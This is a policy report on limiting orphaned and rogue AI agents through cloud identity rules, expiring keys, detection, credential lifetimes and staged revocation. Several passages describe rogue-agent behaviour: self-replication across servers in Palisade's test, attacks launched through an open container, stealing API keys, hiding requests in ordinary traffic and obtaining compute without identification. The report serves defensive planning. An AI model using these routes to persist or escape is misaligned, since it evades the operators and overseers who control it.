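The United States came close to requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. On 29 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, proposed a rule that would have required this of companies that rent out servers and storage. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal implemented a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks and parts of President Biden's order on AI.

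The proposal would have required each US provider to keep a written Customer Identification Program, which the National Law Review compares to the information banks hold on their customers. Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* lists what providers would have had to collect, including names, business addresses, beneficial owners, payment details and the IP addresses used to access the service. Providers and their foreign resellers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. That duty would not have covered an agent that calls a hosted model without training one.

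The rule never took effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a post by a company that sells identity checks, says the final rule was still pending in 2026. It adds that providers will have a year to comply once BIS publishes the final rule, so if BIS published it now, they would not have to comply until late 2027.

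BIS has since turned to chips and to customers linked to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved some chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. VOVE ID reports that the licences now require identity checks. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country.

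Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed and precision. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. A rogue agent renting eight would use about 1% of the threshold, and the rule depends on where a customer's company is based, not on whether a person is running the software.

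Even a strict identity check would miss most of the agents at issue. The engineer who opened the summariser's account may have passed one years ago. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need to open an account with Modal, the cloud company whose platform they used to launch the attack. *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve* (Moyo, 2026) reports that a Modal customer had put an application online that ran code submitted by anyone, with no login. The agents' code ran inside that customer's container, so Modal could have known who the customer was without learning anything about the agents.

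### Expiring keys and inactive accounts

A model provider could make new API keys expire after 90 days by default. An orphaned agent with long-lived keys and a model alias would last nearly three years on average, by the earlier estimate. With a 90-day key, it would stop within 90 days of the last renewal. The default matters because customers rarely change it, as Datadog found with Azure Foundry's long-lived keys.

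Default expiry would shrink the supply of keys to steal, although a rogue agent that controls the account's login could create another key. Most of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian tracked still worked years later, but almost none would have under a 90-day limit. The limit would help much less against a fresh theft like the one of METR's key, which the thief used for only three weeks.

Providers can also close inactive accounts, but this works only if they define inactivity carefully. Google deletes personal accounts that nobody has used for two years, but not company accounts. If a model provider counted API requests as activity, the summariser would keep its account open by running every Monday. If the provider counted only logins by a person, it would close the account of an engineer who had left, but also those of many customers who never needed to log in again after setting up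 a working program. Emailing a warning and briefly suspending the account before closing it would distinguish most abandoned accounts from those that customers still want.

### Anthropic's limits on OpenClaw

In 2026 Anthropic ran something close to an experiment in cutting off agents, though for commercial reasons. Its subscriptions charge a flat monthly fee, and many subscribers had connected OpenClaw to theirs instead of paying for each request. *Tell HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, reproduces an email announcing that from noon Pacific time on 4 April, subscribers could no longer use their plan's limits for "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw". To keep using these tools with the same login, they had to turn on "extra usage", which Anthropic billed separately.

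The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, as saying that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that capacity was limited. The article reports more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations and estimates that one agent working all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of requests, while a top subscription cost $200 a month. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open source. Neither side's argument concerned orphaned or rogue agents.

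The policy then changed several times:

- In May, Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that Anthropic would support outside agent programs on paid plans again, but from a separate monthly credit.
- On 15 June, Anthropic paused that plan. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that use by third-party apps still counted against the ordinary subscription limits.
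- On 7 October, it added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans, for programs that log in with an API key.

The rules for developers are stricter than the June notice suggests. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page bars them from offering Claude logins in their own products or sending requests through their users' subscriptions, and reserves the right to enforce this without notice. An agent that relies on a subscription could therefore lose access again at any time.

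Owners whose agents lost access in April could pay more, switch models or give up. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, one subscriber says the assistant would have cost $25 to $50 a day on metered billing, and calls this unacceptable. Even for this demanding user, that is at most a twentieth of the low end of The Next Web's range, which probably describes extreme cases. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), published a week before the cut-off, showed owners how to move their agents to open-weight models, either hosted ones such as GLM-5 or a version of Qwen3.5 on a computer with 32 GB of memory. It suggested asking a coding agent to make the switch. Other users told Anthropic they were leaving for OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of it. Nobody seems to have counted how many agents moved and how many stopped.

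An orphaned agent on a subscription would probably have stopped on 4 April, because a person had to turn on extra usage. The summariser would have been unaffected, since it uses an API key. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, a weekly run that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 5,000 costs about 38 cents. Higher prices deter heavy users who read their bills, but they are unlikely to stop a small agent whose owner has forgotten it.

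### Detecting agents with no person behind them

eggsyntax recommends that hosts look for servers that call model providers often, and that model providers learn to recognise and block requests from self-replicating agents. Anthropic's April cut-off suggests that a provider can identify a well-known agent program, at least when the program makes no effort to hide. Working out whether anyone is supervising it is much harder, because a forgotten agent and a useful one can send identical requests. eggsyntax expects the two to be difficult to tell apart, and adds that a rogue agent could split its work into requests that look harmless.

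Even a good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 agents, 200 of them unsupervised, and its detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 180 unsupervised agents and 490 supervised ones, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be wrong. Asking the owner of each flagged agent to confirm that it is still supervised would be better than shutting them all down. This would take little effort, and an orphaned agent's owner would not reply. Detection and confirmation work better together than either does alone, since the provider would contact only 670 owners instead of 10,000.

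This works less well for rogue agents. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher quoted in the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (Sizov, 2026), argues that an agent could steal a company's keys and hide its requests in the company's ordinary traffic. The company would then confirm the account in good faith.

### Faster retirement as a tool

If providers retired every hosted model after six months, instead of the 12 to 20 months that most last now, an agent tied to one model version would stop within six months. But this would affect every customer to stop a few agents. Customers would protect themselves with aliases, routing services or open-weight models, all of which let an agent outlive any particular model. Faster retirement could therefore lengthen the lives of orphaned agents. A rogue agent with working access would only need to change the model name in its settings to keep running.

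Providers could use the model retirements they already carry out to stop agents that have no owner. Before Google redirects requests from an old model to a new one, it could require someone to log in and accept the change. This would delay an agent with an owner by a few minutes, while any agent without one would stop on a date that Google had announced in advance.

### Whether sellers can refuse rogue agents

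An agent that runs its own model doesn't need a model provider, but it still needs processors. Researchers disagree about whether sellers could keep rogue agents from getting them. Some think payments would be easy to block. They accept that an agent might get money through fraud, which is hard to stop, but they expect it to have trouble spending the money on computing power. Renting processors means dealing with companies that keep records, and the more work a group of agents does, the easier the group is to find.

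Others reply that the hardware is too widespread. Shops sell gaming cards to anyone, and many small companies rent out data-centre processors with little or no identity check. At least one person has reported renting three machines with eight H100s each without showing identification. An agent could also recruit people to buy hardware, set up a front company, or find a data centre with lax customer checks in a country with looser rules. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR also found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying at scale and thought they could get computing power without legal standing.

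People on the second side still concede that governments and sellers could shut rogue agents out of most of the supply. The two sides disagree about whether the remainder is enough, which depends heavily on the size of the model. A 10 TB model would need at least 16 machines with eight H100s each. At the $3 per processor-hour assumed earlier, these would cost about $280,000 a month, and a customer of that size is hard to overlook. But the Qwen model that Hugging Face recommended runs on one good personal computer. Payment checks could plausibly keep rogue agents from running the largest models, but no check at the point of sale will stop them from running small ones.

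An agent that steals computing power doesn't have to pay for it. Sizov describes a test by Palisade Research, a non-profit group, in which a Qwen model broke into a vulnerable server, copied its weights and scaffold there and started the copy. The copy did the same to the next server, and the chain crossed four machines in under three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed Palisade's test 81% of the time, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released less than a year earlier. Survival on the open internet would be harder, because the test servers had known weaknesses and an owner might well notice a large model running on expensive processors.

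Defences have held against a real attack at least once. Perplexity, an AI search company, reported in December 2026 that an autonomous AI hacker had spent two weeks trying to steal the company's access to models on Amazon Bedrock and failed. As of October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed a full escape as hypothetical, unlike break-ins and break-outs. One counterargument is that the first agent to escape fully may find its computing power inside an AI company. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that an agent there could work out who was on holiday and use their API keys, as Sizov reports.

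### The case for acting early

eggsyntax argued in early 2026 that providers should plan before self-replicating agents appeared, while a few companies could still cut most of them off. A small population is also easier to eliminate than one that has had time to adapt. eggsyntax's warning example is Emotet, a piece of malware whose servers police from eight countries seized in 2021. It was spreading again within a year.

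The part of the argument about few providers has quickly become outdated. If the gap of four to eight months that AISI measured has held, the best open-weight models of December 2026 roughly match closed models from between April and August, which are newer than the ones eggsyntax had in mind. In March, Hugging Face's guide already treated an open model as a practical replacement for Claude, although the company had an interest in promoting one. A model provider that blocks an agent can no longer assume that the agent has no other model to run on.

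The point about small populations still holds, because no self-sustaining population of rogue agents is known to exist. Hosting companies are now best placed to act early, because an agent on an open model needs either a service that runs the model or a server with a lot of memory. Both normally come from a company with a billing system and staff who can investigate.

### When one provider acts alone

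Displacement, the movement of agents from a strict provider to a lenient one, affects only agents that can move. An orphaned agent stays where the engineer left it unless someone has set up a fallback. If DigitalOcean alone began asking owners to confirm their servers, it would stop the orphaned agents on DigitalOcean, and hardly any would move to another host. Making keys expire by default would have the same effect. A provider that wants fewer orphaned agents therefore doesn't need to wait for its competitors, although some supervised customers may leave, as some of Anthropic's said they would in the spring.

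Rogue agents do move. Suppose that a share $s$ of providers run a check that always stops a rogue agent, and that the agent applies to providers at random until one accepts it. On average it needs

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

applications. If half the providers check, that is two, and if 99% check, it is 100, which is still only a few days' work for a program that can fill in forms. A provider that checks alone keeps the agent off its own machines, which may spare it a large unpaid bill, but the agent is just as free as before. The check has to be almost universal to matter, or providers have to tell one another which applicants and stolen keys they have refused, so that each failed application makes the next one harder.

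Governments could require such checks, but only of companies within their jurisdiction. The 2024 US proposal covered American cloud companies and the foreign firms that resell their services. It would not have applied to a foreign company renting out its own servers, which is where a rogue agent would go if all other providers refused it.

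## What shorter lifetimes cost legitimate deployments

A deadline that stops abandoned agents will also stop a useful one if its owner fails to renew the lease in time, for example because of illness. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm this does for agents, but two recent cases show what happens when an industry forces people to renew credentials more often. Browser makers and certificate authorities are shortening the lifetime of web certificates, and npm, the registry of JavaScript packages, has withdrawn its long-lived publishing tokens.

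### Web certificates that last 47 days

A website's certificate proves to a browser that it has reached the right server. The weekly summariser only sends requests, so it doesn't need a certificate, but an agent that receives requests at a web address does. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the maximum lifetime of these certificates. In April 2025 its members voted to shorten that maximum in stages. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) lists the dates.

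| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Renewals a year at that lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 |

Issuers will also have to check more often that a customer controls the domain. They could previously rely on one check for 398 days, but by March 2029 they will have to repeat it after 10 days.

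The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives several reasons for shortening certificate lifetimes. A certificate records facts that were true when it was issued, so if a domain changes hands, the previous owner may still hold a valid certificate for it. Issuers sometimes make mistakes, and a shorter lifetime limits how long a faulty certificate stays in use. It also lets websites abandon a cryptographic method sooner if researchers find a weakness in it. Finally, revocation is unreliable because browsers have to check a certificate's status with another service, which may be slow or fail to respond. Browsers can check an expiry date without contacting another service, which is also the main argument for leases.

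Shorter certificate lifetimes create extra work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000*, reports an estimate by DigiCert, which issues certificates and sells software for managing them, that organisations will have to renew more than eight times as often and complete 40 times as many domain checks. No member voted against the CA/Browser Forum ballot on the cuts, but five of the 30 issuers that took part abstained. *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, a post by AppViewX, another company in the certificate business, argues that the lack of opposing votes hid practical concerns. According to the ballot itself, nobody could work out every effect in advance, and the cuts are spread over three years partly to leave time to change course.

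There is little experience so far from which to judge these costs. The 200-day limit covers only certificates issued since 15 March 2026, so the first ones to run their full term expired around 1 October. A 398-day certificate issued the day before the limit took effect lasts until April 2027. Many people who renew by hand have therefore not yet been affected.

Automated renewal should handle shorter lifetimes better, with some exceptions. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, will cut its default lifetime from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027 and to 45 in 2028. According to Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), programs that get their renewal date from the issuer should need no changes, but somebody has to correct any program with a fixed renewal schedule. For example, a script written for 90-day certificates that renews every 80 days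 would leave a site with a 64-day certificate without a valid one for the last 16 days of each cycle. An orphaned agent that relies on that script would be unreachable during those days, while one with newer renewal software would be unaffected.

A mass revocation in October 2026 showed how slowly certificates are replaced under pressure. GoDaddy, a large issuer, found that 404,607 of its certificates did not match its published policies, and it had five days to revoke them under the forum's rules. It had revoked 170,566, or 42%, by the deadline, according to the incident report in Mozilla's *GoDaddy* (2026). GoDaddy contacted customers by email, text message and phone, and coordinated replacements with government, financial and health services. *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that some of the affected websites belonged to the government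 of Gibraltar. GoDaddy probably delayed some revocations to spare customers an outage, so the 42% doesn't measure how fast customers can replace certificates. Still, the reasoning in the 2025 ballot is that operators should be able to replace any certificate within 24 hours, and many of GoDaddy's customers evidently weren't ready to do that.

### npm's publishing tokens

An npm token lets a program publish new versions of a package. A thief who steals one can send malware to everyone who installs the package. After attackers compromised several popular packages in 2025, GitHub, which runs npm, tightened the rules in steps:

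- In October, it gave new tokens a default life of seven days and a maximum of 90. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) notes that there had previously been no maximum.
- In November, it applied the 90-day cap to existing tokens that could publish. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) set 3 February 2026 as the latest date on which any of them could expire.
- On 9 December, it revoked every token of the older "classic" type. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) adds that a login from a developer's own computer would now last two hours.

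According to heise online's *After major attack*, some maintainers received GitHub's email about the changes three days after the first ones began on 13 October. GitHub also moved the date for deleting classic tokens three times, from mid-November to the start of November, then to 19 November and finally to 9 December.

Each token of the new type covers at most 50 packages, so a project with 210 packages needs five tokens and about 20 replacements a year. A maintainer quoted by Socket, a security company, warned that if npm made it tedious to replace a narrow token with an identical one, many developers would create a broad one instead. Similarly, an engineer who has to renew six narrow permissions for an agent every month may well ask for one that covers everything, and a thief or a rogue agent could then do more with it.

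GitHub's alternative for automated publishing is trusted publishing. The maintainer tells npm once which repository and automated job may publish a package. Each time the job runs, the build service confirms the job's identity, and npm accepts a short-lived credential that works only for that job. The project then has no token to store, replace or leak, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025).

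When GitHub withdrew the old tokens, trusted publishing worked only with GitHub's and GitLab's build services. Customers of CircleCI, a competitor still seeking approval, had to publish by hand or replace their tokens every 90 days. OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* notes that maintainers had to set up trusted publishing separately for each package, and that many of them look after hundreds. GitHub acknowledged "temporary friction" and promised improvements. In September 2026, nearly nine months after withdrawing the old tokens, it began allowing several publishing arrangements for each package. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says that some maintainers had until then relied on workarounds or kept a long-lived token for whatever their one arrangement did not cover.

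### Outages in maintained systems

Expired credentials also stop systems that whole teams maintain. At 4:30 am on 6 December 2018, the British mobile network O2 lost its 2G, 3G and 4G data services, according to Ofcom's *Decision to conclude investigation O2 network outage*. The fault was in software from the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson, which initially attributed it to an expired certificate. Tech Monitor (2018) reported that O2's customers had no mobile data for close to 24 hours and that the fault affected companies in an estimated 11 countries. Sandle (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Ericsson sorry for software glitch that hits mobile services*, that millions of smartphone users lost internet access.

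Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) traced O2's outage to an expired certificate in two versions of one program. The certificate was inside a supplier's product, so a careful list of O2's own certificates might not have included it. The second-generation Chromecast failed for a similar reason. An agent's operator could likewise miss an expiring credential inside a tool that somebody else built.

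Bazel, Google's open-source tool for building software, had automated its certificate renewal, but its certificates still expired on 26 December 2025. Bazel (2026) reports that many of the project's web addresses were inaccessible for about 13 hours and that builds broke for users in many places, because nearly all of them download something from those addresses. EngFlow's *December 2025 Bazel Central Registry Outage* (2026) explains that the renewal process had failed without notifying anyone. The team learned of the problem from its users. Surfing Complexity's *The dangers of SSL certificates* (2025) quotes a Google engineer who linked the failure to new subdomains, which were a routine addition to the system.

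It is hard to know how common such outages are. In the DigiCert survey that Pogorelec describes, 34% of companies had suffered an outage from an expired certificate, but the article gives no sample size, and DigiCert sells a remedy for the problem. The figures are also hard to reconcile, since 40% reported downtime from mismanaged certificates while nearly three-quarters reported at least five hours of downtime from certificate problems in the past year.

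### The cost of human renewal

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and a person spends five minutes on each renewal, long enough to see what the agent has been doing. Suppose also that staff miss 1% of renewals, and that each miss stops the agent. With a term of $T$ days, the work takes

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 5}{60\,T} \text{ hours a day}$$

and each agent stops $3.65/T$ times a year. These numbers are illustrations, not measurements.

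| Term | Staff hours a day | Staff hours a year | Stoppages per agent a year | Stoppages a year, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 83 | 30,400 | 3.7 | 3,650 |
| 30 days | 2.8 | 1,010 | 0.12 | 122 |
| 90 days | 0.9 | 340 | 0.04 | 41 |

Daily approval would occupy more than ten people working eight hours a day, including weekends, and ten of the company's agents would still be stopped on an average day. With a 90-day term, approvals would take one person less than an hour a day.

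The best term depends on how much damage an unsupervised agent does. Let $c$ be the cost of a renewal, $\lambda$ the rate at which agents lose their supervisors, and $h$ the damage that an unsupervised agent does each day. An agent outlasts its supervisor by half a term on average, so the daily cost per agent is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}$$

which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}$$

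Suppose renewing a credential costs $10, with $5 for staff time and $5 for the expected cost of a 1% chance of a $500 outage. If one agent in ten loses its supervisor each year and an unsupervised agent does $5 of damage a day, the best credential lifetime is about 121 days. At $500 of damage a day, it is about 12 days. A company that gives every agent the same lifetime will therefore spend too much on renewing low-risk agents or leave dangerous ones running too long.

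The calculation assumes that missed renewals are independent, but one supervisor's illness could stop a hundred agents on the same morning, much as Bazel's addresses failed together. Operators can reduce that risk by spreading out the renewal dates and naming a deputy, although a deputy who knows nothing about the agents is more likely to approve renewal requests without reading them.

### Who bears the cost

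Shorter lifetimes place a greater burden per agent on small operators. A large company can write renewal software once for all its agents and always has somebody on duty. If someone who runs a business alone takes a two-week holiday, a 30-day lease has a 47% chance of ending during it, compared with 16% for a 90-day lease. Allowing early renewal solves this if the owner remembers to renew before leaving.

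Volunteer projects have the same difficulty without the income. Their lapses also affect their users, since a maintainer who can't publish can't send out a security fix.

Remote equipment may be offline when its renewal is due. An agent that manages instruments on a ship or in a polar station could lose its permission because a satellite link was down that week. With medical equipment, stopping can be more dangerous than running unsupervised for a few more days. Such devices can also be subject to deadlines designed for other systems. The 47-day rule is meant for servers on the public internet, but the CA/Browser Forum acknowledges that people use compatible certificates for other purposes. A hospital can avoid the rule by running a private certificate authority and choosing its own lifetimes, but this creates more work for its IT staff.

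Shorter leases make long scientific runs more likely to be interrupted, because staff have more renewals to miss. A 200-day run needs six renewals on a 30-day lease. If staff miss 1% of renewals, the run has a 94% chance of finishing without a stop. With daily approval it needs 199 renewals, and the chance falls to 14%. A run that regularly saves its progress loses little when it stops, but a telescope observation or a cell culture can't be paused and resumed so easily.

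### The automation dilemma

Software can renew credentials at almost no cost, and the people behind both reforms want it to. But automatic renewal, like refresh tokens, also keeps orphaned agents running.

A volunteer project might use an agent to publish a new version of its package every month, then lose its last maintainer. With a classic npm token, the agent could have continued until December 2025, when GitHub revoked all such tokens. With a 90-day token, it would stop within 90 days. With trusted publishing, it would get a new credential for each release and could continue for as long as its repository and build service did. Trusted publishing is by far the safest of the three against theft, and it spares maintainers the token renewals they complained about, but the need for renewal was the only thing that would have stopped the abandoned agent.

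Web certificates work the same way. Software that follows Let's Encrypt's advice renews a 64-day certificate after about 43 days. The issuer checks that the applicant controls the domain, and an orphaned agent's server will pass that check until the domain registration lapses, even if certificate lifetimes are cut to 47 days or six.

Automated renewal also needs some upkeep. In June 2026 the renewal system at Certainly, a certificate authority, broke after a change in a program it relied on. According to the incident report hosted by Mozilla (2026), the system restarted every day, failed to obtain new certificates and went back to expired ones. Staff noticed about a week later, during a monthly review, and restored the six affected sample websites within hours. An orphaned agent with the same fault would probably have stayed broken. Automatic renewal therefore replaces a fixed deadline with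 an occasional random failure, so in the hazard model the agent lives longer and its lifespan has no upper limit.

A compromise is to automate every part of renewal except the decision. Software can prepare the request, list the agent's recent actions and install the new credential, while a person only approves or refuses. If that takes 30 seconds, 1,000 agents on a 90-day term need under six minutes of work a day. But a decision that quick is easier to make without thinking.

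### Human renewal for powerful permissions only

Operators can save most of this time by requiring human renewal only for permissions that agents could use to cause serious harm. If 50 of the 1,000 agents hold such permissions, renewing them every 30 days takes about eight minutes a day instead of 2.8 hours.

npm is moving towards this arrangement. Some of its tokens let automated jobs skip two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that a person gives when logging in. Since July 2026 these tokens can no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change who may publish a package. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that a thief could previously have used one to take over an account and make more tokens. From about January 2027 they will also lose the power to publish directly. A job will still be able to prepare a release, which a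 maintainer then has to approve. The volunteer project's agent could go on preparing monthly versions after everyone had left, but none of them would reach users.

It is hard to decide which permissions are powerful. npm's 90-day limit does not apply to read-only tokens, and the restricted tokens will still be able to read private packages. Read access alone can be harmful. The weekly summariser only needs to read its mailbox, but anyone who took control of the summariser could search the mailbox for contracts and password-reset links. An operator who sorts permissions by the damage they allow, rather than by whether they can change anything, will probably put mailbox access in the group that needs a person.

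### Grace periods and reduced access

A grace period, which lets an agent keep working after a missed renewal, has to outlast the longest likely interruption to the renewal service. Let's Encrypt's *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* (2025) describes one that lasted seven hours and 47 minutes. An agent that renews its credential after two-thirds of the term has the last third in reserve, so it would need a term of more than 23 hours to be sure of surviving that outage. Holidays require a longer reserve. A week's grace would have given Bazel's team time to return from Christmas, but only if someone had received a warning. That warning should come from a separate system that checks expiry dates.

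If staff catch nine in ten missed renewals during the grace period, each agent on a 30-day lease would stop about once in 80 years instead of once in eight. But the grace period also extends the life of every orphaned agent. With a week's grace, an agent runs for an average of 22 days after losing its supervisor instead of 15, and for at most 37.

The operator can limit what an agent does with that extra time by withdrawing its access in stages. The agent should lose its means of acting before its means of reporting. For the weekly summariser, a sensible sequence would be:

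1. On day 30, when the lease lapses, it loses permission to change the code repository.
2. On day 37, it loses the mailbox. It can still post in the team's chat channel, where a fixed message explains that nobody has renewed the agent and how to do so.
3. On day 44, it loses its model and stops.

The chat message reaches the colleagues who use the summaries. If they want the agent, one of them can take it over, and if nobody replies in two weeks, it probably isn't needed.

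Equipment that must not stop suddenly can fall back to a simpler mode. An agent at a remote weather station could lose permission to change the instruments' settings while the station kept recording. A hospital could return a device to fixed settings a clinician had approved, though it would have to test that mode as carefully as the normal one.

Gradual withdrawal suits orphaned agents better than rogue ones. A rogue agent that lost its first permission on day 30 would have two weeks to look for a replacement, using a working model and a mailbox. If an operator has reason to suspect an agent, revoking everything at once is safer, even though it causes an outage.
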